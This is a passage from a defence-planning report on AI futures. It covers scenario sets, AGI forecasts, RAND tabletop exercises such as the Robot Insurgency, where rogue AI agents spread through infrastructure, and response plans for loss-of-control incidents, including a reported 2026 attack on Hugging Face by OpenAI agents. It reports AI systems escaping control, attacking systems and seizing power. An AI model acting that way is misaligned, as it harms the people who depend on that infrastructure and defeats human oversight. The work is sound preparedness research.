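The second axis is a weakness because it sorts scenarios by who won. Planners hope to learn that from the exercise, but each author starts with the result and looks for a path to it. Some scenarios also fit their categories only loosely. Cold War 2 counts as decentralised although two countries dominate it, and in the Corked Bottle both great powers secretly continue the development that has supposedly halted.

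The Ottawa organisers started from causes instead. They varied how far AI has advanced by 2030 (five levels), whether people can reliably control it (yes or no), and whether many actors, two or one have the most advanced systems. Multiplying five by two by three gives 30 combinations, from which they chose five:

- **AI Stall:** AI is hardly better than in 2026 but more reliable, and nearly everyone uses it.
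- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is very capable and seems one breakthrough short of AGI.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more superintelligences exist, and each obeys its owner.
- **Hyperpower:** there is one superintelligence, and it obeys its owner.
- **Rogue ASI** (artificial superintelligence): nobody controls the superintelligence, or superintelligences.

The organisers preferred extreme cases because governments neglect them. They left out a scenario in which AI progress stops at AGI, because they thought many fast copies of an AGI would soon produce something far more capable. They consider obedient superintelligence very unlikely by 2030, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

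Uncontrollable AI has its own scenario only at the level of superintelligence, because the organisers expected weaker systems to be easier to control. Yet the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far short of superintelligence. Precarious Precipice mentions agents escaping control, and its discussion group worried about "autonomous agent collusion", but only as side risks in a scenario about economic upheaval. A ministry that had planned only for the five headline scenarios would not have prepared for weaker agents escaping control, which happened first.

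Both projects vary the technology and its makers much more than the forces that would use it. Pavel and colleagues admit that their interviewees were mainly AI experts, which may have tilted the scenarios towards technical questions. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Black (2026) argues that organisation, culture and doctrine will also determine how AI affects the military balance. A navy should therefore consider varying, in its scenarios, how fast it and its likely opponent can get new AI into service. A fleet that updates its software weekly could use a breakthrough much sooner than one that updates only at each refit.

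Scenario writers can easily vary too many things. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* began with 25 parameters, which would give more than 33 million combinations even if each could take only two values. The published version has five scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. A planner can start with a similarly long list but should keep only the two or three variables that would change the decision.

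### Choosing the period

The Ottawa scenarios take place in 2030. The organisers write that moving the date to 2027 or 2035 would only make some levels of AI more likely and others less. That may be true of the technology, but the date also affects how a navy can respond. By 2027 it can change its orders, training and some software, while by 2035 it could also have new equipment. The RAND outcomes have no date, so planners can't use them to judge whether a given measure would be ready in time.

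Scenario writers must also decide whether to set the story before or after AGI arrives. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the ambiguous period beforehand carries the greatest risks. That period deserves at least one scenario, because officials would have to act while their advisers still disagreed about what the technology could do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' advice in one RAND exercise depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI.

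Forecasts made in 2026 give planners a very wide range of dates. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, had two relevant questions open on 26 July. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported the views of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
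| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes several language, mathematics and game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
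| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, relies more on trends. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's task-length measure at four to four and a half months. If that trend continued from the 16 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, seven doublings would bring the measure to about 2,000 hours, or a working year, by the second half of 2028. AI would then complete half of the tasks that take a person a year. This is only an extrapolation from the limit of what METR can measure, and a system that fails at half of year-long tasks could still fall short of AGI.

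Part of the spread comes from definitions. RAND Europe (2025) counts AI as AGI if it matches people on most economically useful cognitive work, whereas Pavel and colleagues require it to perform any intellectual task that people can. A system could meet the first definition years before the second. The Metaculus question about a model car also depends on robotics, which matters little to a planner worried about cyberattacks. Definitions don't explain the whole spread, though, because the experts' date would be hard to reconcile with a trend that reached year-long tasks in 2028, unless progress slowed sharply or the last few occupations proved very difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute has itself warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

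The institute's experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, and their median date of 2050 assumes AGI arrives before 2100. Their chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%. A planner who read 2050 as an even chance would overstate their view.

It is better to start with how long each measure takes than to average the dates. The midpoint between 2028 and 2050 is 2039, which is not the middle estimate of any of these forecasts. If protecting a command network takes four years, a navy that wants it ready by the earlier Metaculus date is already late, and one that wants it ready by the later date must start by 2028. A planner who trusts only the Forecasting Research Institute's experts can wait, but should say openly that the decision depends on that one forecast. The choice of ships raises the same problem over much longer periods.

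*AI National Security Scenarios* handles the disagreement another way, arguing that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to plan. If a measure would prevent a tenth of the damage expected if such AI arrives, a 5% chance justifies spending up to 0.5% of that damage on it, which is a lot of money for a very large catastrophe. But this limit depends heavily on the assumed tenth, and nobody has good evidence for that number. A low probability can therefore justify planning in general without showing that a particular plan is worth its cost.

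### Writing the story and using it

The participants in Ottawa were security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. They received a background paper in advance and discussed the scenarios in groups, under a rule that let them repeat what others said but not reveal who said it. Hypercompetition had two versions, with either companies or states in control, and so did Hyperpower, with either the United States or China in control. Each scenario came with assumptions, likely economic and security effects, possible responses and a short narrative.

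The group working on AI Stall, the mildest scenario, concluded that adoption alone would transform national security, as criminals gained new skills and whole sectors came to depend on the same few systems. Participants in the Precarious Precipice scenario feared that people would forget how to do automated work by hand, which is a practical concern for a navy whose crews must keep a damaged ship running.

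The groups that discussed superintelligence had different fears. The Rogue ASI group put human extinction, enslavement and loss of power first, while the group whose scenario had two rival state-owned systems worried that a government might misjudge the other's strength and act pre-emptively. Several participants in the American Hyperpower group identified nuclear war as the main risk, because a rival might strike before the gap in power became too wide. They added that it hardly mattered whether the superintelligence was real if the rival believed it was. This is Mitre's fifth problem, which the participants reached independently by working through a scenario.

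The Chinese version went less well. Its group identified no benefits, and some participants called it the worst thing that could happen. Members assumed that an American superintelligence would be safer for Canada because the two countries are allies. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, the suggestion was to hope that Canada would be on the Americans' good side. Some of this judgement may be right, but the group reacted more to which country owned the superintelligence than to what it could do. Organisers could avoid this by not naming the country until they had recorded the group's advice.

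In the closing discussion, one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands. Many of RAND's interviewees thought instead that a world with few AGIs would be easier to govern, and that one with many would let untrustworthy actors obtain them. Both views may be correct, because the first concerns tyranny and war and the second concerns crime and accidents. A planner has to decide which of these dangers the force exists to prevent before judging whether centralisation is good or bad.

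The Ottawa paper sorts possible responses into "no regrets" actions, useful in most futures, and "necessary bets", useful mainly in one. The no-regrets actions include protecting computer systems from attack, monitoring AI incidents, and keeping copies of essential knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. The necessary bets include "kill switches" for superintelligence and an international ability to stop anyone from creating it. The usual advice is to take the no-regrets actions now and keep the bets ready, but the paper argues that governments may need to carry out both as soon as possible, because a breakthrough might leave no time to act.

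That can't apply to every bet. Under AI Stall, the list includes removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, while under the Precarious Precipice it includes limiting overall adoption if AI begins to displace human decision-makers. A government could prepare both policies but not fully carry out both. Some of the no-regrets actions could also cause regret. One is limiting AI in key military decisions, which a commander might regret in a war against an opponent who had accepted no such limit.

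Narratives also fail when they skip the part in which officials could intervene. Pavel and colleagues do not try to explain how the AGI Coup happens, because they think human models of regime change fit AGI poorly. This is honest, but it gives a defence staff no moment at which to act. In the Ottawa Hyperpower text, the owner of a superintelligence has "effective omnipotence" over everyone without one. Participants who accept that have little left to discuss, but some objected that the machine would still need energy and supply chains.

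### Why vivid stories mislead

A detailed story feels more probable than a bare statement, although each added detail makes it less probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested this on 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first.

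Using several scenarios doesn't necessarily help. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) had specialists work through scenarios for countries they knew, and their probabilities for the different futures then added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, whose forecasts were usually better, inflated their probabilities most. None of these experiments concerned AI, but people are probably no more careful about a subject they have even less experience with.

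Pavel and colleagues describe the opposite error by quoting the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". To counter this habit, their study selects outcomes for impact rather than likelihood. A ministry that banned vivid scenarios would keep its planners from treating them as likely, but the planners would go back to dismissing unfamiliar outcomes.

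The simplest remedy is to ask for probabilities before anyone reads the story, preferably from people who had no part in writing it. They should estimate the probability of the event alone, such as "China and the United States are at war by 2035", separately from any account of how AGI caused it. Asking for counts instead of percentages also helps. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of people gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. When the question instead asked how many men out of 100, 25% made this mistake.

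Planners can also require the scenarios' probabilities to add up to 100%, with a line for "something else". Both the RAND and Ottawa sets would need that line because they leave out most possible futures. The Centre for Future Generations gives each of its scenarios two endings, which reminds readers that the same beginning can lead to different outcomes. Tetlock's results suggest caution about this approach, because the second ending adds another vivid story.

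### Naming the signposts

A signpost is an observable event, agreed in advance, that shows planners which future is arriving. The idea comes from assumption-based planning, a method that RAND developed for the US Army. Its users list the assumptions a plan depends on, work out which could fail, and choose signposts that would show one failing. They then decide how to keep those assumptions true and what to do if they fail.

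Pavel and colleagues drew on this method but published no list of signposts. Their assumptions would support one, and a naval staff might begin like this:

| Assumption | Possible signpost | What to prepare for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only large firms and states can build AGI | A small laboratory matches last year's best model at a hundredth of the cost | Many capable attackers, as in the Wild Frontier |
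| AI helps attackers and defenders equally | In two successive naval tests, AI finds security holes faster than staff can close them | Tighter control of models, as in the New '90s |
| People can turn AI systems off | A command can't complete an exercise with its AI switched off | Dependence that could lead to an AGI Coup |
| Rivals accept chip restrictions without using force | China links military movements near Taiwan to the supply of chips | A war of the kind in Mushroom Cloud Computing |

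The third signpost is the most useful of these because the navy can test for it at any time and still have time to correct the problem. Many others would appear too late. The Ottawa group that imagined a secret Chinese superintelligence expected outsiders to notice it through China's sudden success in health, technology and trade, when it might be too late to respond.

Signposts also have to distinguish one future from another. In the Precarious Precipice, agents in 2030 complete coding and engineering tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview already reached that range in early 2026, at least for tasks the model completed half the time. This shows that AI hasn't stalled at its 2025 level, but not whether progress will stop before AGI. The organisers treated a plateau and continued fast progress as nearly interchangeable because people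 living through a plateau couldn't know it would last. A better signpost for telling the two apart would be whether AI was shortening the time laboratories needed to develop the next model.

Officials have shown interest in such lists. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought members of Congress, including Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, together with security experts to discuss which warning signs would mark a move towards more general and autonomous AI. In Ottawa, participants asked for objective measures, with a response ready for each threshold. A planned response turns a signpost into the trigger of a contingency plan. Without one, officials who learn that a threshold has passed still have to work out who should do what.

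## Rehearsing a crisis with officials

Officials can practise deciding who should do what before a real threshold is crossed. They usually do this in a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based game in which participants play officials responding to a written scenario. RAND has published enough about its "Day After AGI" series for another organisation to run one of the exercises. Players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. They learn that something has already gone badly wrong and must recommend what the president should do.

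In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why RAND starts from a crisis. They think AGI's possible effects are too large and uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly through policies adopted in advance. They think policy is more likely to develop in response to incidents, so they want to know what a government could usefully prepare beforehand.

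### Running the exercise

The exercise lasts two hours and the players need no preparation, which lets the organisers repeat it with many different groups. Anyone who wanted to copy it would proceed roughly like this:

1. **Write the scenario.** It takes place 12 to 18 months ahead and should be both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to transformative AI. Unless the scenario changes something, politics, technology and known security weaknesses stay as they are today.
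2. **Recruit ten to 16 players.** RAND began with offices that already worked on AI policy, then added agencies whose duties AGI might affect, and asked invitees for more names. It wanted technical experts and policymakers without technical training in the same room, because a real crisis would involve both.
3. **Assign the roles.** A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who runs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of one post but needn't imitate anyone who has held it.
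4. **Play the first turn.** An expert briefs the group from invented intelligence and public reports, and answers questions. The players work out what the crisis means for national security, discuss options that their fictional staffs have drafted, and agree on advice to the president.
5. **Play the second turn.** The expert returns with news that makes the crisis worse or takes it in an unexpected direction. The players advise again, and then judge their first advice with hindsight.
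6. **Reason backwards.** In some runs the facilitator also asks what somebody should have done earlier to prevent the crisis or limit the harm. RAND calls this backcasting.
7. **Compare the notes.** Notetakers record what the players wanted to know, what they wished they had, and which plans they lacked. Analysts then look for patterns across several runs of the same scenario.

Two hours leaves little time for discussion. If the briefings take 20 minutes, the 14 players share the remaining 100, which gives each about seven minutes to speak across both turns. That is long enough to find out that two departments disagree about closing a port, but probably not to resolve the disagreement.

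### Where the format comes from

RAND first used the "Day After" method for nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises for the US Air Force, with more than 200 participants from government agencies, Congress, the armed services, the press and research institutes. One series used a scenario in which Moscow had lost central control of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The others were set in the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. Players mostly preferred to stay out of the Soviet and South Asian crises, where they saw no immediate threat to vital American interests, and to engage militarily in the other two.

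The project was openly exploratory. It surveyed the policies that people in Washington were likely to consider, and each series ended with a paper that set out the issues and options for a hypothetical president.

In 1995 RAND adapted the method to attacks on computer networks, then called information warfare, for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs between January and June, built around a future conflict with Iran that threatened Saudi Arabia. Players soon stopped treating it as a distant regional war, because networks in the United States were as exposed as those on the battlefield. In the third and final step, they considered what the government should do next. Backcasting in the AGI series has much the same purpose as this step.

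The military paid for both of those projects. RAND started the AGI series itself and funded it from its own income and gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing funders of work on AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. This arrangement lets RAND choose subjects that a ministry might find embarrassing, but it also means that no military client is waiting for the results. The 1993 report ended with a chapter on what the Air Force should conclude, whereas Smith and colleagues address the US government in general and recommend no action to any particular service.

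### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. It was set in late 2025 or early 2026, slightly less than the usual 12 to 18 months ahead.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It struck cyber-physical systems, which are computer-controlled machines and equipment such as driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. Someone who breaks into the software can control the physical equipment. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks worldwide, but the government can't establish who is responsible. The players must still advise on how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

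The second turn is set a week later. The government now knows that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. They have spread through computer-controlled systems around the world and begun to act on their own, for example by taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

Smith and colleagues combined an AI-enabled cyberattack with loss of control because an AI that escaped control would have to act through computer networks, at least at first. This makes the scenario useful even to people who doubt that AI will escape control, since the first turn would play out the same way if a hostile state had launched the attack.

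### Why the attacker's identity mattered so much

In every run the players discussed who had most likely done it, and their advice followed from the answer:

| Suspected attacker | What players thought it required | Part for China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
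| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Necessary partner |

The players thought these responses were mutually exclusive. The conflict is clearest when China is the suspect, because the United States could hardly mobilise around Taiwan while asking Beijing for close technical help. The responses to terrorists and to a rogue AI conflict less, since China's cooperation would help with both. But investigators looking for terrorists would focus on finding people, and might leave copies of the software running.

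Wrongly identifying the attacker could be disastrous. If Washington mobilised against China and the attacker was a rogue AI, it would have antagonised the government whose help it most needed, and perhaps started a war. If it shared its findings with Beijing and China was the attacker, it would have shown an enemy how much it knew. Waiting avoids both mistakes but gives self-copying agents more time to spread, as they did during the week between the two turns.

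Uncertainty also affected how forcefully players wanted to act. In other cyber crisis games, described in a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure whether a government was behind the attack. One player wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". But Smith and colleagues noticed that players who didn't know whether more attacks were coming favoured more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. Real officials would feel pressure both to wait and to act, and might be tempted to retaliate before they knew who had attacked them.

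The players therefore looked for no-regret actions that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the cyber-defences of critical infrastructure and military command networks, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles. Some of these actions would do harm, since a hospital, for example, might depend on an isolated data centre. But the government could reconnect the data centre the next day if it had made a mistake, whereas it couldn't undo a strike on China.

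### What the players wished they had

Smith and colleagues drew a list of seven capabilities from the discussions:

| Capability | Purpose | Runs that raised it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted shutdown of cyber-physical systems, together with the companies that make and run them | Stop infected machines without stopping everything | All four |
| Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks | Study the agents, trace their origin, and tell an accident from an intentional attack | All four |
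| Flexible ways to deter other states | Keep rivals from exploiting the crisis | Number not given |
| Means of counterattacking a rogue AI | Isolate or destroy it | All four |
| Secure communications | Coordinate when the agents may control ordinary networks | One |
| Backups for finance, food, health care and other infrastructure | Restore services that are beyond repair | All four |
| A back channel to China about rogue AI | Build familiarity beforehand and coordinate in the crisis | All four |

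Targeted shutdown proved very difficult. The players didn't know which systems were deployed, which were most vulnerable, or whether anyone could coordinate shutting them down. For a list of vital infrastructure, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's official sectors, which are far too broad to identify individual facilities, such as pumping stations, to disconnect first. Private companies own most of the machines, and many were imported, so foreign manufacturers would have to help. Some players argued for physical switches because an intruder might disable a software-based one. In the backcasting discussions of two runs, players raised security and civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches in so many products.

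The players suggested counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. These weapons disable electronics across an area, so they could also wreck the equipment the players were trying to save. Because the players knew nothing about the agents' goals, they couldn't judge whether a threat or an offer would work. They asked for a better understanding of how a rogue AI might think.

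The number of runs in which players raised a need is a poor guide to its importance. In all four runs, players recommended close coordination with companies, allies and civil society, but Smith and colleagues record only one group pointing out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network this coordination relied on. In their opening summary, however, they write that "many participants" wanted secure communications, which suggests that more players noticed the problem than the detailed account shows.

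A playbook, in RAND's sense, is a prepared procedure for using such capabilities. The players wanted five:

- **Public messaging.** Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about what people should do. Some favoured a kind of civil defence, in which citizens might destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others thought vigilantes would destroy equipment that the country needed to recover.
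- **International cooperation.** Diplomats would need arrangements that they could activate quickly, whether the attacker was a state or an AI.
- **Shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure.** The plan would have to specify how to turn systems off without causing a second catastrophe for the people who depend on them.
- **Continued AI research under attack.** Some players in every run expected that only defences using AI would be adequate against AI-enabled attacks, so developers would have to keep working through the crisis.
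- **Rules of engagement for new kinds of threat.** Existing concepts don't cover an autonomous opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

None of these playbooks is a contingency plan yet, because the players didn't settle who would be responsible for each one, what event would trigger it or who could lawfully order a shutdown. They told RAND that the United States hadn't done the thinking such a plan required.

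### What other exercises add

Some of the strongest evidence from real officials comes from Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

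In this scenario, criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large numbers of cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and harming a strategic asset. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anybody can download, run and alter. Any influence the government had over the first company is now of little use, because criminals can switch to a model with few safeguards.

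The Europeans struggled with an earlier decision than the Americans did, which was whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They spent time debating this when they could have been responding. Robot Insurgency players didn't have to debate it, because 26 people were already dead when the meeting began. A real emergency might well start with a slow rise in ordinary crime, and the European exercises are better preparation for that. Like the participants in Ottawa, the European officials wanted thresholds agreed in advance.

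They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they had to ask its developer, which had an obvious interest in the answer. Public funding could have given the government a right to more information if officials had asked for that right before the crisis. The Europeans found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence. This could settle part of the American argument about civilians, since a government can tell a water company to disconnect its pumps without asking the public to smash robots.

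In the Viral Uplift scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, which starts a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants, far more than the Robot Insurgency had. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That would be just as valuable in a natural pandemic, so a government could justify buying it whatever it believed about AI. The players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or fundamentally changes them, and about whether to restrict AI models or target the people who might misuse them.

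Identifying a culprit matters less in Two Moonshots, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months and an American company then claims to have reached it. Over six runs, Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would favoured aggressive measures that would need to bypass normal government procedure. Investigators can sometimes trace a cyberattack, but no agency could determine whether the advantage would last in a two-hour meeting, or perhaps even in a year.

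These four reports cover only 23 of the runs. Girven, who writes for the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in roughly the first year, and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. At two hours per run, that averages 13 or 14 players. RAND claims hundreds of simulations on its page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

Other designs could test things that RAND's format leaves out. In RAND's two-hour exercise, players had to advise on a crisis. The exercise in Ottawa gave its groups a full day, but they discussed possible futures instead. Some groups that study AI risk run longer games in which players represent rival governments and AI companies, and the crisis develops from their decisions. One player may act as the AI, with goals that the others don't know. A player in that role would be useful in the Robot Insurgency, where the agents follow a script and can't react to a shutdown.

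The military had a small part in the Robot Insurgency. RAND invited people from the Department of War, and several military officials took part, but as advisers to a fictional president. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that policymakers keep running wargames on AI and cyberattacks. For a navy, the most useful next step would be to replay the first turn with a fleet commander, a network chief and a port authority in the main roles. They would have to decide which ships sail, which connections to cut, and who has authority over a civilian contractor's cranes.

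### How much the results can prove

Smith and colleagues treat RAND's games as a way to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they affect one another. They plan to run each scenario many more times before judging which policies are best. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction, though he also calls the accumulated runs "a growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI.

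For the Robot Insurgency, that base is rather narrow:

| Run | Current or former officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Analysts from RAND and elsewhere made up 33 of the 50 players. Their views show what people who study AI policy would advise, which may differ from what a cabinet would do. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of current and former officials. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion, so any difference in the fourth group's behaviour could be due to its experience or to those changes. Agreement across all four groups is more informative, because a need that both junior analysts and officials noticed probably doesn't depend on who was playing.

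For most purposes, RAND also has only four independent observations, one for each run, rather than 50, because people who argue for two hours influence one another. One persuasive former deputy secretary could change the advice of a whole group.

The script accounts for some of the findings. It hid the attacker's identity and included a question about how to respond to that uncertainty, so it is unsurprising that players discussed attribution. Players who had accepted an invitation to an AGI exercise would also suspect AI sooner than a duty officer would on an ordinary day. The notetakers were looking for issues, capabilities and playbooks, including ones that the discussion only implied, so the lists partly reflect the analysts' interpretation.

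These weaknesses matter less for the main conclusion about attribution. Anyone can check the argument that Washington can't mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, and it would be just as sound if only one player had made it. But the claim that officials would rank secure communications below backup systems would need a survey of a much better sample.

The wish lists show only what players believed would help. Players wanted a targeted shutdown, for example, but no group played through the crisis with that capability so that its results could be compared with those of a group without it. RAND plans to move towards such comparisons by rerunning the scenario with rapid attribution or better-protected infrastructure, and by asking players to criticise draft playbooks. A proper comparison would keep the scenario fixed, recruit perhaps 16 similar groups of officials,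 and give a playbook to eight of them chosen at random. Judges who didn't know which groups had the playbook could then compare the speed and quality of the decisions. With 12 players in each group, this would take 192 people, fewer than took part in the nuclear exercises of the early 1990s.

Even that experiment would show only whether a playbook improved decisions inside the game. The scenario's author decides whether a shutdown succeeds and how long attribution takes. A real investigation could take a month or never reach a firm conclusion.

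Exercises can also alarm people. Molander and colleagues found that players almost always came to see information warfare as a more serious problem as the exercise went on, and their own view changed in the same way. They may have learned how hard the problem was, or several hours spent on a frightening scenario may have made it seem more likely. RAND could distinguish these explanations by asking players for probabilities before the exercise and again some weeks later.

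The 1995 runs are the best reason to take the recent findings seriously, and also a reason for some pessimism. Players in 1995 already worried that the United States might not know who was attacking it. They wanted one office in charge, an immediate assessment of vulnerable systems, and a minimum set of networks that would keep the country running. In 2026, European officials still lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was. The 1995 players broadly agreed that shutting down infrastructure would be an ineffective defence, and some doubted that it was possible in a crisis. Players in 2025 wanted to do it in every run, although they too doubted that the government could.

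A tabletop exercise can't resolve that doubt, but navies could test parts of it directly. A naval base could disconnect its shore networks for a weekend, with warning and safety crews standing by, and record which ships could still load fuel, receive orders and leave port.

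## Planning a response to AI agents outside human control

Being able to run a naval base with its shore networks disconnected is one part of a response plan. The plan must also cover how officials will learn that AI agents are out of control, trace and stop the agents, and restore what has broken. It must set out what to tell other governments and when to use force.

Planners don't yet agree on which incidents a response plan should cover. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) records that loss of control appears in California's Senate Bill 53, a bill in the US Senate and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers only cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) counts any event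 in which AI systems act outside human control and in ways that their developers or users didn't intend. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits Vermeer's definition but probably not Gruetzemacher's, so it might not have triggered a plan that used the narrower definition.

### Predd's argument for planning ahead

Joel Predd of RAND called for contingency plans for AGI futures in *Riding the Coming Wave* (2025). RAND's exercises are based on the view that American AGI policy will develop mostly through responses to crises, and Smith and colleagues, who include Predd, cite his paper for this view. If it is right, a government will face its first crisis before it has a settled AI policy, but it can still decide beforehand who would respond and with what resources.

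*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) supports the argument with three cases in which events overturned a president's plans. The attacks of September 2001 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope for stable relations with Moscow. In each case, policymakers could see many of the trends but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms they might take. Chorev and Predd expect that AI could overturn a president's plans in the same way this decade, perhaps within the current presidential term. They ask leaders to prepare whether or not those leaders think AI will advance quickly.

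These cases show that surprises are common, but it is harder to show that plans would have helped. Influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19, according to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. A detailed plan for one kind of runaway agent could fail in the same way.

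Mengesha and colleagues would plan around the capabilities needed to respond. They imagine a model that copies itself to rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it today, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need to get the model shut down. Officials can answer those questions without knowing how likely the event is. Mengesha and colleagues would then repeat the questions for a wide range of scenarios and invest in the capabilities that many of them require.

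The choice of scenarios still matters. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. A navy that wrote only scenarios about Chinese cyberattacks would have the same problem. This weakens Predd's case for having plans less than it might seem to, because officials can write plans around capabilities as easily as around a single scenario.

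### Detection and notification

The companies that build the most advanced models are usually best placed to notice when one escapes control. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that detection depends on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. Models may behave differently in a test than in use. An open-source model may go unmonitored once someone has downloaded and altered it.

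Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) treats this as a problem of "indications and warning", the intelligence services' term for watching for signs of an attack. Developers' safety policies contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that these differ between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

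The July attack is the best public test so far of how quickly news travels. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and from Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the attack began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
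| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | 46 |

The victim made the attack public four days before the developer traced it to its own agents. Companies and research organisations took every step in the table, and no defence body appears in it. Officials may have learned more in private, but a navy that relied on public announcements would have known about the attack on a major supplier of AI software for four days before learning that an AI had carried it out.

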